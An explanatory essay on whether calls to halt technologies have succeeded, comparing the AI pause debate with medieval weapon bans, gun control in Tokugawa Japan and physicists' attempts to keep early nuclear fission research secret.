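# When calls to halt a technology succeed: gunpowder, nuclear weapons and AI

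## What it means to halt a technology, and why AI is compared with gunpowder and the bomb

A call to halt a technology is a demand that the people developing it stop, either temporarily or permanently. Since 2023, the most prominent calls have concerned artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of some AI companies have asked for the work to slow down or pause, and some want the most ambitious part of it to end. Their opponents think a pause is impossible or unwise. Both sides appeal to history, often citing gunpowder, which spread around the world, and nuclear weapons, which only a handful of states possess.

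### What "stopping" can mean

The word "stop" covers several different policies, and a precedent for one of them may be no precedent for another.

A halt stops the development of a technology, temporarily or permanently. For example, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. A pause, or moratorium, is a halt that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 2023, asked laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

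A ban is a legal prohibition on making, holding or using something, with no planned end. Bans and halts overlap (Miotti's proposal is both), but a ban can be much narrower. For example, states have banned laser weapons designed to blind people without halting the development of lasers.

Non-proliferation keeps a technology from actors who do not yet have it, while those who have it keep it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states kept their bombs and the other members promised not to acquire any. Managed adaptation lets development continue while laws, defences and institutions change to limit the harm, as with the European Union's AI Act. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons. It places the Act among the initiatives that borrow from other sources, such as product-safety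 law.

"Restraint" is the general term for any decision not to develop, spread or use a technology that an actor could have pursued. A state that lacks the engineers to build a bomb therefore does not show restraint by going without one, and counting such states would overstate how often restraint has occurred.

Whether restraint worked has to be judged separately on four results: whether development stopped, whether spread was limited, whether use was limited, and how long the restraint lasted. If every laboratory had obeyed the 2023 letter, development of the most advanced AI systems would have stopped for six months, but GPT-4 would have stayed on sale and people would have used it as before. A non-proliferation treaty can succeed for decades without removing any warheads from the states that already have them. One historian can therefore write that a weapon was brought under control and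 another that nobody could stop it, and both can be right because they are measuring different results. How long a halt lasted also has to be compared with how long it was meant to last, since six months would fulfil a six-month pause but would be an early failure for a permanent ban.

### What there is to control in AI

The AI models now in dispute, such as those behind chatbots, are very large sets of numbers. These numbers start out close to random. To train a model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it, and after each batch a program adjusts the numbers slightly so that the model's output comes closer to the data. The resulting numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

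Training a model takes computing power, or compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Running a finished model also takes compute, but far less for a single answer. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. Developers train frontier models by running many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Most of these chips are graphics processors (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia.

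Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. They could therefore be what arms-control specialists call a chokepoint, an input so scarce, traceable and concentrated among a few suppliers that controlling it controls the technology. Hatz reports that several proposals treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. A model's weights, by contrast, are a file, and someone who steals it does not need to repeat the training.

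Other features of AI make control look harder. AI is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, has uses across most of the economy, so a government that restricts it gives up more than a weapon. AI may also have poor distinguishability, meaning that an outsider cannot easily tell a forbidden activity from a permitted one. A data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one doing ordinary commercial work, and an inspector who can see the building may still not know what the chips inside are computing. Poor distinguishability makes verification harder, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply.

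### The letter that put AI third

The comparison of AI with gunpowder and the bomb owes much to the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which concerned weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. These would include an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet set criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because humans choose their targets. The letter repeated an existing description of such weapons as "the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms".

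The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the time of the announcement, according to *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The signatories included three CSER advisers, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell. More than 34,000 people have now signed. Eleven years after the letter, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling on states to open negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

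By itself, the famous phrase only ranks autonomous weapons in magnitude with two inventions that changed how wars are fought. It leaves open whether anyone could have stopped either of them. On that point, the letter contrasts AI weapons with nuclear ones. It argues that autonomous weapons need no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials, so once a major power pressed ahead, its rivals would follow and the weapons would become cheap and ubiquitous, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The letter cites as encouraging precedents the agreements against chemical and biological weapons and the treaties on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space, all of which scientists in the relevant fields had supported.

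The letter also compared one kind of weapon with others. People now apply the comparison to AI as a whole, including systems that write software or help with medical research. This broader comparison needs its own argument.

### How an argument from analogy works, and where it breaks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that infers a further similarity between two things from similarities already accepted. Applied to technologies, the argument is roughly that case A had outcome X because of features F, AI also has F, and so we should expect X with AI. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), an overview of the psychology of analogy, calls the conclusion carried over from the known case to the new one a "candidate inference". The term fits because even a good analogy gives its conclusion only some degree of support.

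One common argument is that nuclear weapons stayed in few hands because they require fissile material, which is scarce and hard to produce. Frontier models require advanced chips, which are also scarce and hard to produce, so governments could keep these models in few hands too. An argument like this can fail in three places.

People who say that a technological race cannot be declined, because a rival is always close behind, often cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. They may have the history wrong. The project began from fear of a German bomb, which the physicist Leo Szilard set out in a letter that Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) points out that Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build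 one. Germany was much further behind than the Americans believed, and any lesson drawn from the project has to allow for that.

A comparison can also fail when its history is right but the feature it relies on did not cause the outcome. Fissile material was already scarce in 1946, when the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan to place dangerous nuclear work under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came two decades later. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, hold that it became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both saw an interest in limiting the further spread of nuclear weapons. If they are right, scarcity made control practicable but was not enough to bring it about, and an argument about AI that rests only on scarce chips omits the political conditions that control also requires.

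The comparison may also fail because AI lacks the relevant feature of the earlier technology. The 2015 letter argues that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no hard-to-obtain raw materials. Whether the same is true of frontier models is disputed, since their developers do need a scarce input, at least during training.

*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* recounts the distinction philosophers draw between "vertical" relations, which connect properties within one domain, such as scarce uranium and the small number of nuclear states, and "horizontal" relations, which connect the two domains being compared, such as uranium and chips. It also reports the philosopher Paul Bartha's complaint that the usual guidelines for judging analogies rely too heavily on horizontal relations. The same could be said of much public argument about AI, which focuses more on whether AI is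 like the bomb than on why the bomb's history went as it did.

The lack of a feature can also support opposite conclusions. Because autonomous weapons need no rare material, the signatories of the 2015 open letter wanted a ban before an arms race began. Someone else could conclude from the same fact that a ban would be hopeless. The two positions differ on whether states can keep to an agreement that they can't enforce by controlling a scarce input. The bans on chemical and biological weapons are better evidence on that question than the history of uranium.

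### The nuclear comparison in 2026

In current debates, AI is constantly compared with the bomb and occasionally with gunpowder. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls the nuclear comparison "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and media accounts of AI, and shows that people use it for opposite purposes. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race towards advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the current competition "Manhattan Project 2". Others look to the NPT, or to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, for ideas about how to control AI.

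Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN secretary-general, is among those who want control. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that she called in September for regulating AI the way the world regulates nuclear weapons. She added that the United States and China would have to agree on the technology's future, according to a Lithuanian version of the story, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). In July, Yvette Cooper, then British foreign secretary, drew a parallel with the nuclear safety efforts that followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to The National's *'Minimise catastrophes'* (2026).

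Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower comparison at Davos in January when he said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In the vocabulary above, this is an argument for non-proliferation, and it would leave American development untouched. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the comparison "lunacy". NDTV's *'Lunacy'* reports that he also addressed the chokepoint, claiming that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos, one of its most capable models, on a fairly mundane amount of computing capacity, of a type abundantly available in China.

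Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* quotes another objection Huang made at Stanford. He said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his own family, but would recommend atomic bombs to nobody. This is a fair point about general-purpose technology but a weaker one about scarcity, because training a frontier model takes thousands of linked chips, far more than the graphics card in a home computer.

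Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA and another candidate for the UN post, also has doubts. He said in a July debate that an "IAEA for AI" would be difficult because developers build models in such a diffuse way. Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* reports that he preferred a collaborative platform for agreeing on rules of behaviour. Guterres used a different nuclear precedent. He told the Security Council in November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers have to answer for them, and Xinhua quotes him asking for the same standard for AI. He meant nuclear power stations, which governments license and inspect while they operate, and that is a model for managed adaptation. Calls to treat AI like nuclear technology can therefore mean quite different policies, depending on whether the speaker means reactors or weapons.

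In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth likes the Cold War metaphors but sees a limit to them. The old metaphors for rivalry, such as two scorpions in a bottle, all describe humans handling a technology that has no aims of its own. Kluth asks whether they would still apply if AI models became players themselves. We can't answer that from the precedents, because the question never came up with earlier weapons.

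### Two rival claims

Advocates of an AI pause argue that states and scientists have held back dangerous technologies before, including some they could have built and profited from, when they saw the danger clearly and had some way to check on one another. They add that frontier AI depends on chips that few firms can make, and that few companies train the leading models. They conclude that a pause is feasible and should come before the technology spreads further.

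The rival reading is that technologies that bring wealth or military advantage get built and then spread. Restraint has lasted only where the forbidden technology was of little use or depended on a scarce input that made it easy to control. AI is useful almost everywhere, and anyone can copy a set of weights. On this reading, a pause would collapse or bind only those who respected it, so effort should go into managed adaptation instead.

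Some versions of this second reading rest on technological determinism, the broader view that technology follows its own course and people can only adjust to it. According to Technology and Society, most specialists reject determinism in favour of accounts in which social groups shape what gets built. One can doubt that a pause on AI would hold without being a determinist, and only the historical version of the claim can be tested against evidence.

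Whether a pause is possible is also a different question from whether it is wise. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reports that Huang called fears about AI's existential threats a "distraction" that is "not grounded on science". Huang is denying that there is a danger worth pausing for. Past cases can show how often restraint held and under what conditions, but they provide much less evidence about how dangerous AI is. Someone who agrees with Huang about the danger could accept every favourable precedent and still oppose a pause.

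## Gunpowder: medieval bans, European adaptation and Tokugawa Japan

### The crossbow canon of 1139

The best-known medieval attempt to ban a weapon came before Europe had guns. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a meeting of Catholic bishops in Rome, condemned "that murderous art of crossbowmen and archers, which is hateful to God" (Canon 29, in a translation quoted on the forum History Stack Exchange). This church law covered ordinary bows as well as crossbows, though popular accounts often present it as a ban on the crossbow alone. It protected only Christians. Anyone who broke it faced excommunication, which Kucharski (2024) equates with civil death in the society of the time.

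The council tried to limit the use of these weapons, and only against some targets. It did not ask anyone to stop making or improving them. The canon did not forbid using crossbows against Muslims, and the Fitzwilliam Museum's *The crossbow in battle* recounts how Richard I of England did so to devastating effect on crusade.

The canon had very little effect within Europe. Richard and his rival Philip Augustus of France both employed large numbers of crossbowmen against fellow Christians, and a crossbow bolt killed Richard in 1199 while he was besieging a castle in France. Over the following century the English crown made or bought up to hundreds of thousands of bolts a year, according to the historian David Bachrach, whose work in the royal accounts is described in *English government bought many millions of crossbow bolts during thirteenth century* (2013).

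Conrad III of Germany may have complied with the canon's ban on crossbows. "Unilateral Disarmament: 1139 A.D.", a 1961 article in *The Nation*, claims that he kept them out of his armies for thirteen years while he tried and failed to persuade other powers to do the same. As its title suggests, the article was probably written with nuclear weapons in mind. The evidence is thin, and nothing suggests that Conrad gave up ordinary bows, which the canon also covered.

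The canon failed partly because the weapons worked and were already a normal part of war. *War and Chivalry*, quoted on the same forum, argues that churchmen were extending the Peace and Truce of God, an older effort to restrain fighting among Christians, rather than outlawing a frightening new weapon. Commanders ignored them, it argues, because archers were so effective. Marek (2023), in *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a study of how medieval churchmen thought about the ban, finds that theologians and lawyers did not apply it to a "just war". This was a large exception, since few rulers have thought their own wars unjust.

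Marek concludes that the canon was mainly meant to limit war itself. If so, it is weaker evidence about weapons bans than people usually assume. It did not stop development or spread, and it barely limited use even briefly. But the theologians and lawyers who interpreted it allowed an exemption that almost any army could claim, and it included no way to check compliance. A ban like that would probably have failed with any useful weapon.

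Some medieval rulers did forgo a better weapon, though not because of the Church. The longbow outperformed the crossbow for more than a century, yet only England made it a mainstay of its army, while France and Scotland kept the crossbow. The economists Douglas Allen and Peter Leeson offer an explanation in a 2015 article, whose abstract Schneier (2016) reproduces in *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision*. Longbows were cheap and easy to make, and a ruler who adopted them had to train large numbers of his subjects to shoot. A king unsure of his throne had reason to avoid that. The choice hurt the French at Crécy in 1346, where English archers could loose five or six arrows for every bolt from France's hired Genoese crossbowmen.

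### Why European states adapted to firearms

People objected to guns on moral grounds as fiercely as they had to the crossbow. Martin Luther is said to have called cannon and firearms "cruel and damnable machines" and blamed the devil for them, in a remark reprinted in The New York Review of Books. The Kirkus review of the book on Japan discussed below also mentions a failed European backlash against firearms.

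European states could not act on such feelings. Morillo (1995) points out in *Guns and Government* that from about 1450 their wars increasingly threatened the survival of smaller states. Cannon could break the high stone walls of a medieval castle, so a ruler who refused to use them would have struggled to take his rivals' strongholds or defend his own. He also could not be sure that his neighbours would refuse too. The pope had been unable to enforce a rule on crossbows even when all of western Europe recognised his authority, and after the Reformation much of it no longer did.

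The historian Geoffrey Parker has given the best-known account of how states adapted, which Morillo summarizes before arguing against it. In Parker's account, Italian engineers designed a low, geometric fortress, the *trace italienne*, that could withstand bombardment. Attackers could no longer count on knocking down the walls and had to mount long sieges, which took more men. Armies grew, and governments had to become more efficient to raise and supply them. Nobles who could not afford cannon lost much of their power to defy the crown from behind their own walls.

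Governments also tried to control the ingredients of gunpowder and the ownership of guns. Several claimed special rights over saltpetre, its main ingredient. A ruler could secure his own supply but could not deny one to his neighbours, because workers could extract saltpetre from the soil of stables and dovecotes almost anywhere. Under Henry VIII, the English Parliament restricted handguns and crossbows to wealthier subjects. Some rulers on the Continent banned the wheel-lock pistol, which needed no burning match, so a robber could carry it loaded under his cloak. These laws dealt with crime, poaching and public order, and did not restrict what armies could buy.

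Europe's response to gunpowder is the strongest historical case for managed adaptation. Nobody stopped firearms from being developed or spreading, but European societies survived. They built defences that worked against cannon, brought most heavy guns under central government control and partly restricted who could carry small ones. None of these measures required an agreement that a rival could secretly break.

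Europe's adoption of gunpowder made war more destructive. Campaigns covered more ground, lasted longer and did more damage to the people in their path. The Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648 killed millions in central Europe, mostly through the hunger and disease that armies brought. Some of the adaptations made matters worse. On Parker's account, better fortresses led to longer sieges and so to bigger armies. European rulers adapted mainly to win, and limiting the harm from guns was at most a secondary aim.

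Historians disagree about how much of this guns caused. Morillo thinks that stronger governments came first and that armies already moving in that direction then took up guns. He points out that infantry with pikes, which needed no gunpowder, were central to the new armies. He also notes that the castles Edward I built in Wales were as large and as hard to surround as many sixteenth-century forts, yet did not require armies as large as the later ones. In Europe, guns and strong governments developed together over several centuries, which makes it hard to tell which caused which, so Morillo turns to Japan to separate the two.

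Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. Simpler firearms had reached Japan earlier, but 1543 is still a useful marker. Morillo finds that strong governments and mass armies were taking shape in Japan long before that date, whereas they should have appeared some decades after it if guns had created them. From the end of the Onin War in 1477, Japan was in effect a set of small independent states under warring lords, the daimyo, who gave their territories legal codes, taxes and paid soldiers. By 1491 Hojo Soun, one of the first daimyo, was already using the income from conquered land to pay for his army and officials.

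Japan and Europe differed in many other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. But if Morillo is right, European states coped with gunpowder partly because they were already building the institutions to do so, and a society without such institutions might not adapt as well.

### Perrin's claim that Japan gave up the gun

Japanese smiths were producing copies of the Portuguese guns within two years. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) reports that one side brought 10,000 gunners to a single battle in 1575, and that a Japanese army landed 40,000 in Korea about twenty years later. The figure of 10,000 is probably too high, but by the 1590s guns were clearly central to Japanese warfare. The wars ended soon afterwards. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603, and his family governed Japan from Edo, now Tokyo, until 1867.

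Watt was reviewing *Giving Up the Gun*, a short 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, by lupusyonderboy, quotes Perrin's thesis that a civilised country with high technology "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" and go back to a more primitive one. The samurai, the hereditary warrior class, had spent their lives mastering the sword, the spear and the bow, and they resented that a farmer with a little training could shoot them dead. The Tokugawa brought gunmaking under their control, gradually ordered fewer guns and kept paying the gunsmiths whether or not they made any. On Perrin's account, the Japanese did without guns for more than 200 years after 1637.

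An essay in the online library of the Nippon Foundation lists three of the other reasons Perrin gave for the change: a wish to restore a code of ethics that guns had undermined, a reputation for strength that made foreign invasion unlikely, and contempt for a Western culture that the Japanese associated with guns, Christianity and commerce. The essay is sympathetic to Perrin but expresses doubt that ethics or taste could settle a matter of national survival.

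While serving in the Korean War, Perrin was surprised to learn that a Japanese army with guns had reached the Chinese border centuries before the Americans did. Almost thirty years later, he offered Japan's experience as encouragement to a world trying to control nuclear weapons. He admitted that it was "no exact analogy", according to Rain's *Giving Up the Bomb*, which reviewed his book together with one on the dangers of nuclear war. But he thought Japan's example disproved the idea that technical progress is beyond human control. People could guide it, he wrote, and "even stop" it.

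Watt enjoyed Perrin's story but doubted that events in a feudal society, closed to the outside world and in a long period of peace, could show that technology in general is controllable. His objection holds even if all of Perrin's facts are correct. Historians of Japan later disputed the central one.

### The guns that stayed in the villages

Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, presents the findings of Japanese historians, especially Hisashi Fujiki, Kouichi Takei and Manabu Tsukamoto, to readers who know the subject only through Perrin. She also credits David Howell, one of the few historians outside Japan to have refuted Perrin. These historians argue that the Japanese never gave up guns. The weapons moved from the battlefield to the farm, where peasants used them to hunt and to keep boar, deer and other animals off their crops.

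In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had nearly finished unifying Japan, ordered peasants to surrender their weapons, mainly to distinguish the samurai, who could wear two swords in public, from everyone else. People who accept Perrin's account often trace Japanese disarmament to this "sword hunt". The first article of the decree listed firearms, but the second, which mentioned only swords and short swords, was closer to what officials did. Surviving orders from the time allow peasants to keep guns for hunting pests.

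Local records show that peasants in the Matsumoto domain held more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while warriors held only 200. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, the lord's survey counted 1,630 peasant guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. The villages on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns among 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns by 1836. One estimate puts the number of guns in circulation across the country during the Tokugawa period at 150,000 to 200,000, but it was based on the size of the samurai population, so the true number may well have been higher.

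Events around the date Perrin chose also count against his thesis. In 1637 an estimated 14,000 peasants rose against their lords in the Amakusa uprising, also known as the Shimabara rebellion. They seem to have been good shots because they hunted regularly, and a government force several times their number had difficulty defeating them. Afterwards one of the local lords confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels. If the shogunate had wanted to rid the country of guns, this would have been the time to begin, but the new lord it appointed returned the confiscated weapons in 1639.

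The samurai also continued to train with guns and display them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they rejected guns as dishonourable. Schools of marksmanship multiplied and had produced more than 200 instructional scrolls by the end of the period. From 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a salvo of gunfire, and lords travelling to Edo paraded their musketeers along with their archers and spearmen.

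Enomoto is interested in why people with so many weapons so rarely used them on one another. She attributes this partly to fear, since an ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose people took up bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water. Villages also policed themselves. One refused to renew a man's permission to use a gun because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave the weapon to someone they trusted.

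Lords and peasants also kept to an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Protesters who brought guns to an uprising fired them as signals. A lord who broke it risked punishment by his superiors and loss of standing with the people he governed. The Amakusa uprising was one of the rare occasions when both sides used guns to kill.

### What the shogunate did control

The critics' case can also be overstated, because the Tokugawa controlled guns more tightly than most European governments of the time could have, even though they did not abolish them. In 1607 Ieyasu made Nagahama, one of the main gunmaking towns, the only authorised centre for producing firearms and gunpowder. Its smiths were forbidden to work in other provinces or share their methods, and they had to report to Edo before selling a gun. When orders became scarce and some smiths left or changed trades, Ieyasu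 appointed a magistrate to keep the rest in Nagahama. He also paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not, which removed the temptation to sell guns secretly. By 1632 magistrates were enforcing similar rules on gunpowder and ammunition.

The shogunate also cut off supplies from abroad. It restricted the building of ocean-going ships in 1605, confined European traders to a few ports and expelled the Portuguese in 1639, leaving the Dutch as the only Europeans still there. Guards at checkpoints on the roads to Edo searched for weapons. Lords had to spend part of their time in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there, in effect as hostages, which made rebellion expensive and dangerous.

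Controls on ordinary owners came later. In 1657 the shogunate limited guns in the region around Edo to hunting and protecting crops, and from 1661 hunters there needed a licence. The shogun Tsunayoshi extended similar controls to the whole country in the 1680s. Officials in Matsumoto counted 1,040 guns, probably in the same survey that Enomoto cites. They allowed 540 to stay, 439 of them for scaring animals, and confiscated the other 500. In the larger domain of Kishū they approved about 7,000 guns and confiscated about 8,000. The survey is good evidence that guns were common in the villages, but it also shows that officials removed roughly half of those they found.

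Enforcement was uneven. The shogunate had to repeat the 1661 order in 1675, and some lords made little more than a token effort to enforce it. Since villagers needed more guns than the licensed makers could legally sell them, a trade in "hidden guns" developed. When inspectors searched for these guns in the early nineteenth century, they mostly registered them and did not punish the owners.

Gun production nevertheless fell. The workshops of Sakai, another gunmaking town, produced 3,883 guns in 1653, so the monopoly given to Nagahama in 1607 can't have been complete. By about 1700 they made only a small fraction of that number, and between 1695 and 1715 the number of gunsmiths in the town fell from 67 to about 20.

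Peace explains some of this, since a country without wars needs fewer weapons, but not all of it, because Sakai's best years came decades after the last major campaign. The sharpest falls followed the controls of 1657 and Tsunayoshi's measures, which suggests that regulation also had an effect. But gunsmiths elsewhere took some of Sakai's customers, so the national decline was probably less steep.

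Technical progress in Japanese firearms nearly stopped. The Japanese had known since 1643 of the flintlock, which ignites its powder with a spark from a flint instead of a burning match. A Dutch captain presented one to the shogun Yoshimune in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities. European armies adopted newer designs, while in Japan the matchlock remained the dominant firearm for more than three centuries, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism.

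### How much of Perrin's claim survives

The blogger lupusyonderboy, who admits to being no expert, suspects that the historians, having shown that Perrin misread the causes, were too quick to deny that Japan abandoned firearms. This criticism is partly right. Development did stall without a ban, and people rarely used guns against one another for about two centuries, a longer period of restraint than most arms-control treaties have achieved. But the spread of guns was only partly limited, and peasants in some domains owned more of them than the warriors did, so Japan had not reverted to the sword.

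Perrin's "voluntarily" is also misleading. The shogun kept his own guns and restricted what his subjects and vassals could have, for much the same reason that a nervous French king might have preferred the crossbow. He was not giving up a weapon among equals, either alone or by mutual agreement. This was closer to non-proliferation inside one country than to a halt. He could send inspectors into a domain, punish its lord and hold the lord's family in Edo, which no government can do to a nuclear-armed rival. He also had no foreign enemy at hand, so he lost nothing immediate by letting his weapons fall behind.

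That changed in 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with a squadron of American warships to demand that Japan open to foreign ships and trade. People in the countryside had already begun to use guns against one another again, as villagers had been arming against roving gangs since the 1840s. Now Japan's rulers saw that they could not defend the country with what they had, and they began to rearm. The shogunate was by then too weak to rearm while keeping the lords disarmed, so it had to let them buy modern weapons for themselves. Within fifteen years, some of those lords had helped to overthrow the shogunate.

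## Failed attempts to stop the atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–1952

The Tokugawa shoguns could restrict guns because they ruled nearly everyone in Japan who might make or use one. The physicists who first tried to hold back the atomic bomb had no such power. They worked in countries that would soon be at war with one another, and they could only ask their colleagues, and later their governments, to wait.

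### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist behind Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, had worried about an atomic bomb since 1933, when he was a newly arrived refugee in England. He realised that if an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, each of those could set off another reaction, and so on. About 80 doublings would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium, though Szilard did not yet know that uranium was the right element. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

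The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists responded coolly. They thought the chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind, and they suspected he wanted the patent to make money.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process soon named fission. Szilard, by then in New York, shared his worries with Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Fascist Italy. Fermi doubted that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and he answered the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose laboratory was one of the few that could settle the question. He warned that bombs might follow and promised to cable if the Americans agreed to hold back their results. Two days later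 Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French published. Their paper in *Nature* on 18 March showed that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia group had just found the same thing. German troops had marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and Szilard and his friend Edward Teller pressed Fermi to keep the finding secret. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view, and he asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay the group's papers. The physicist Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals not print them until it was safe. Manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists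 promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along with the plan, although he doubted that a bomb was practicable or that anyone could keep the secret.

Joliot-Curie refused. The US government's official 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes this to an American letter that had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart, who drew on interviews with the participants, found several other reasons. The French believed in open science, and they thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They needed to publish first to raise money for their research. They also could not believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind it. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing.

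On 22 April the French published a measurement showing that each fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials met secretly to discuss fission, and the war office began a project immediately afterwards.

American physicists kept publishing fairly freely for about another year. Their self-censorship became more or less complete in 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for journals to send sensitive papers to a review committee. In May, at Szilard's request, Louis Turner held back a letter explaining how to make the element now called plutonium, a second bomb material. But in June the *Physical Review* still published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium.

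Szilard wanted to keep results from Germany while laboratories in friendly countries carried on working. This was a form of non-proliferation, and even complete success would not have halted the research. By August 1939 he was urging the American government to look into the bomb.

### The withheld graphite measurements

The best-known claim for the value of this secrecy concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that very pure graphite would work. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, working in Heidelberg, measured an absorption more than twice Fermi's figure and concluded that graphite was useless. The Germans then relied on heavy water, most of which came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly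 sabotaged. On this account, Germany failed to build a working reactor, and so had no source of plutonium, because Fermi's result was kept secret.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, accepts that Fermi's silence probably forced the Germans to depend on heavy water. But he also notes that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements for graphite in a prominent journal in 1940, which the Germans do not seem to have noticed.

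*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) goes further and denies that Bothe's supposed mistake was decisive. Scientists on both sides used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, so even the American data were less reliable than assumed. The Americans' real advantage was exceptionally pure petroleum coke, from which they could make good graphite. Bothe's sample, from Siemens, contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any graphite Fermi considered. It really was impractical as a moderator, and giving up on it was a reasonable wartime decision.

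If that is right, the Germans could have learned from Fermi's paper that better graphite was worth having, but they would still have had to obtain it. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, was already investigating boron contamination in 1941. Nazi policy had also driven out many of Germany's best physicists, and most German reactor experiments arranged the uranium in inefficient layers.

*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises Katja Grace's study of whether Szilard's efforts reduced the danger from nuclear weapons. MIRI works on risks from advanced AI and wanted to know whether Szilard was a useful example. Grace concludes that he caused physicists to withhold many sensitive results and probably slowed the German programme, on average across the ways events might have gone. She adds that this may have made little difference, because the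 programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

Hatz describes Ord as more sceptical, because Ord stresses how much Soviet spies learned. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed Moscow a summary of the secret British study of the bomb in September 1941. Later informants supplied the idea of using plutonium and a detailed description of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The secrecy also helped reveal the project, because Soviet physicists noticed that well-known names had vanished from American journals and inferred that secret work was under way.

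Ord and Grace disagree less than they seem to. Like Grace, Ord credits Szilard with keeping the graphite and plutonium papers out of print. He is more sceptical of secrecy because he judges how well the whole wartime project withstood determined spying, whereas Grace mainly considers unpublished papers and a German programme that seems to have done little spying on the Americans. Neither claims that secrecy stopped the bomb. At best, it delayed some competitors while the United States built one.

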